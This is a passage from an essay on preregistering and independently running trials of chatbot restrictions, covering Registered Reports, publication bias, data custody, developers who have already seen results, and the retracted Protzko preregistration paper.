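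Registration at least makes a bad choice of endpoint public while there is still time to object. Registered Reports give objectors more influence, because researchers submit their plan to a journal for review before collecting data, and the journal may agree in advance to publish the study whatever it finds. A reviewer can then insist on a measure of belief accuracy before anyone knows which arm will score better on it.

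Acceptance in advance also reduces the temptation to leave a disappointing result unpublished, although a company can still withdraw. The *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a longer guide to the checklist, cites a sample of 326 medical trials whose protocols were approved in 2012. Ten years later, 21% were still unpublished. According to the guide, trials go unpublished mainly because investigators or sponsors do not submit the results. A trial of a restriction therefore also needs a contract that lets the outside researchers publish without the developer's consent.

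The study by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that registration need not discourage discovery, since its exploratory finding about social satisfaction reached the title. Still, researchers may hesitate to report an unexpected finding, or readers may dismiss it because it was not in the plan. Researchers can also explore one random half of the data and test what they find in the other half. This lowers the power of the test. A trial with 2,450 people per arm and no baseline measure has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.08 standard deviations, but in half the sample the difference would have to be 0.11 for the same chance of detection. A separate trial is better for small effects, such as those on wellbeing.

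Vagueness is a more practical problem. Goldacre and colleagues found a public pre-trial protocol for only 29 of their 67 trials and had to rely on registry entries for the rest. Even good registrations have gaps. The plan by Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, omits the formula for effect sizes. Researchers can find most gaps by writing the full analysis code in advance and running it on invented data. They can then give a second analyst the written plan and the same data, but not the code. If the second analyst gets a different answer, the plan is too vague.

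### When the developer has already looked

The hardest objection to answer is that a dated record shows when the endpoints were registered, but not whether anyone had already seen results. A company that runs user tests every week could compare the two models privately, learn that the unrestricted one scores higher on satisfaction but lower on belief accuracy, and then register a supposedly new trial with satisfaction as its primary endpoint. The record would be correctly dated but would give no protection against choosing an endpoint to suit the results.

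Some evidence from medicine suggests that a sponsor's interests affect a study's conclusions. The SPIRIT guide cites a review of 75 methodological studies in which industry-funded research was 1.34 times as likely as other research to reach a favourable conclusion (95% interval 1.19 to 1.51). The evidence on measured effects is less clear. Eight other studies found no significant difference on average, but treatment effects looked about 12% more favourable in trials with a high risk of funder influence. Sponsors may therefore find it easier to influence conclusions than data, though companies that test chatbots on their own users have more control over both than most drug companies do.

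Having an independent group hold the data reduces the problem. The group can recruit participants, assign them to arms, send the questionnaires and keep the answers until it has completed the registered analysis. It should do this itself rather than rely on a promise of access. Of 224 covid-19 trials described in the same guide, researchers had stated in a registry that they would share data from 68, but data from only 50 became available. Outside custody protects questionnaire and quiz answers better than ratings or time spent chatting, because a developer that runs the chatbot on its own servers can see the ratings and chat times as they arrive. Running both models on an outside server would prevent this.

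Custody cannot remove what the developer already knows, so the registration should list every earlier user test of either model, or of a similar restriction, with the results. A developer could lie, but a false statement in a public record carries more legal and reputational risk than silence. Public results from earlier tests are also useful, for example when researchers set the sample size.

Researchers can run a pilot on a separate sample, pool its two arms and remove the labels. This lets them learn how many people drop out, how widely scores vary and how well the baseline predicts the final score, without learning which model did better. They then leave the pilot participants out of the main trial.

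### Claims of preregistration that nobody checked

In 2023, Protzko and colleagues argued in *Nature Human Behaviour* that good research practices make new social science findings highly replicable. According to *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023), they reported that 86% of their replications succeeded and attributed much of this success to practices such as preregistration and large samples. One co-author was the executive director of the Center for Open Science, a leading advocate of preregistration. The team stated that it had preregistered its own analyses.

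Bak-Coleman and Devezer reported in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour* that replicability had not been the project's original outcome and that the researchers had not preregistered their analyses of it. The researchers originally planned to study whether effects shrink simply because scientists investigate them. According to *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023), when the two critics first asked, the researchers could not tell them whether any registration covered the published analyses.

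The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, after an investigation of more than seven months. In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, Jessica (2024) describes serving as a reviewer in the investigation and quotes the retraction notice. The reasons included the missing preregistration, incomplete reporting and "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". The authors have disputed parts of this account.

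This case shows that expert authors, peer reviewers and a leading journal can all let a claim of preregistration through without checking it against a document. It is not evidence that preregistration fails, because the central analyses were not preregistered, and one retraction cannot show how often such claims are false. The critics could check the claim because the project's files were public, whereas the files of a trial kept inside a company would not be.

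Jessica reasonably doubts that such practices can turn weak research into solid science. Registration could not have fixed the paper's other main weakness: it credited good practices with a high success rate without comparing them with anything else. A trial of a restriction avoids that weakness by assigning users at random. To avoid the missing registration as well, the researchers can publish a table that matches every reported result to a line of the dated plan, and the journal can ask someone outside the team to check each match before publication.
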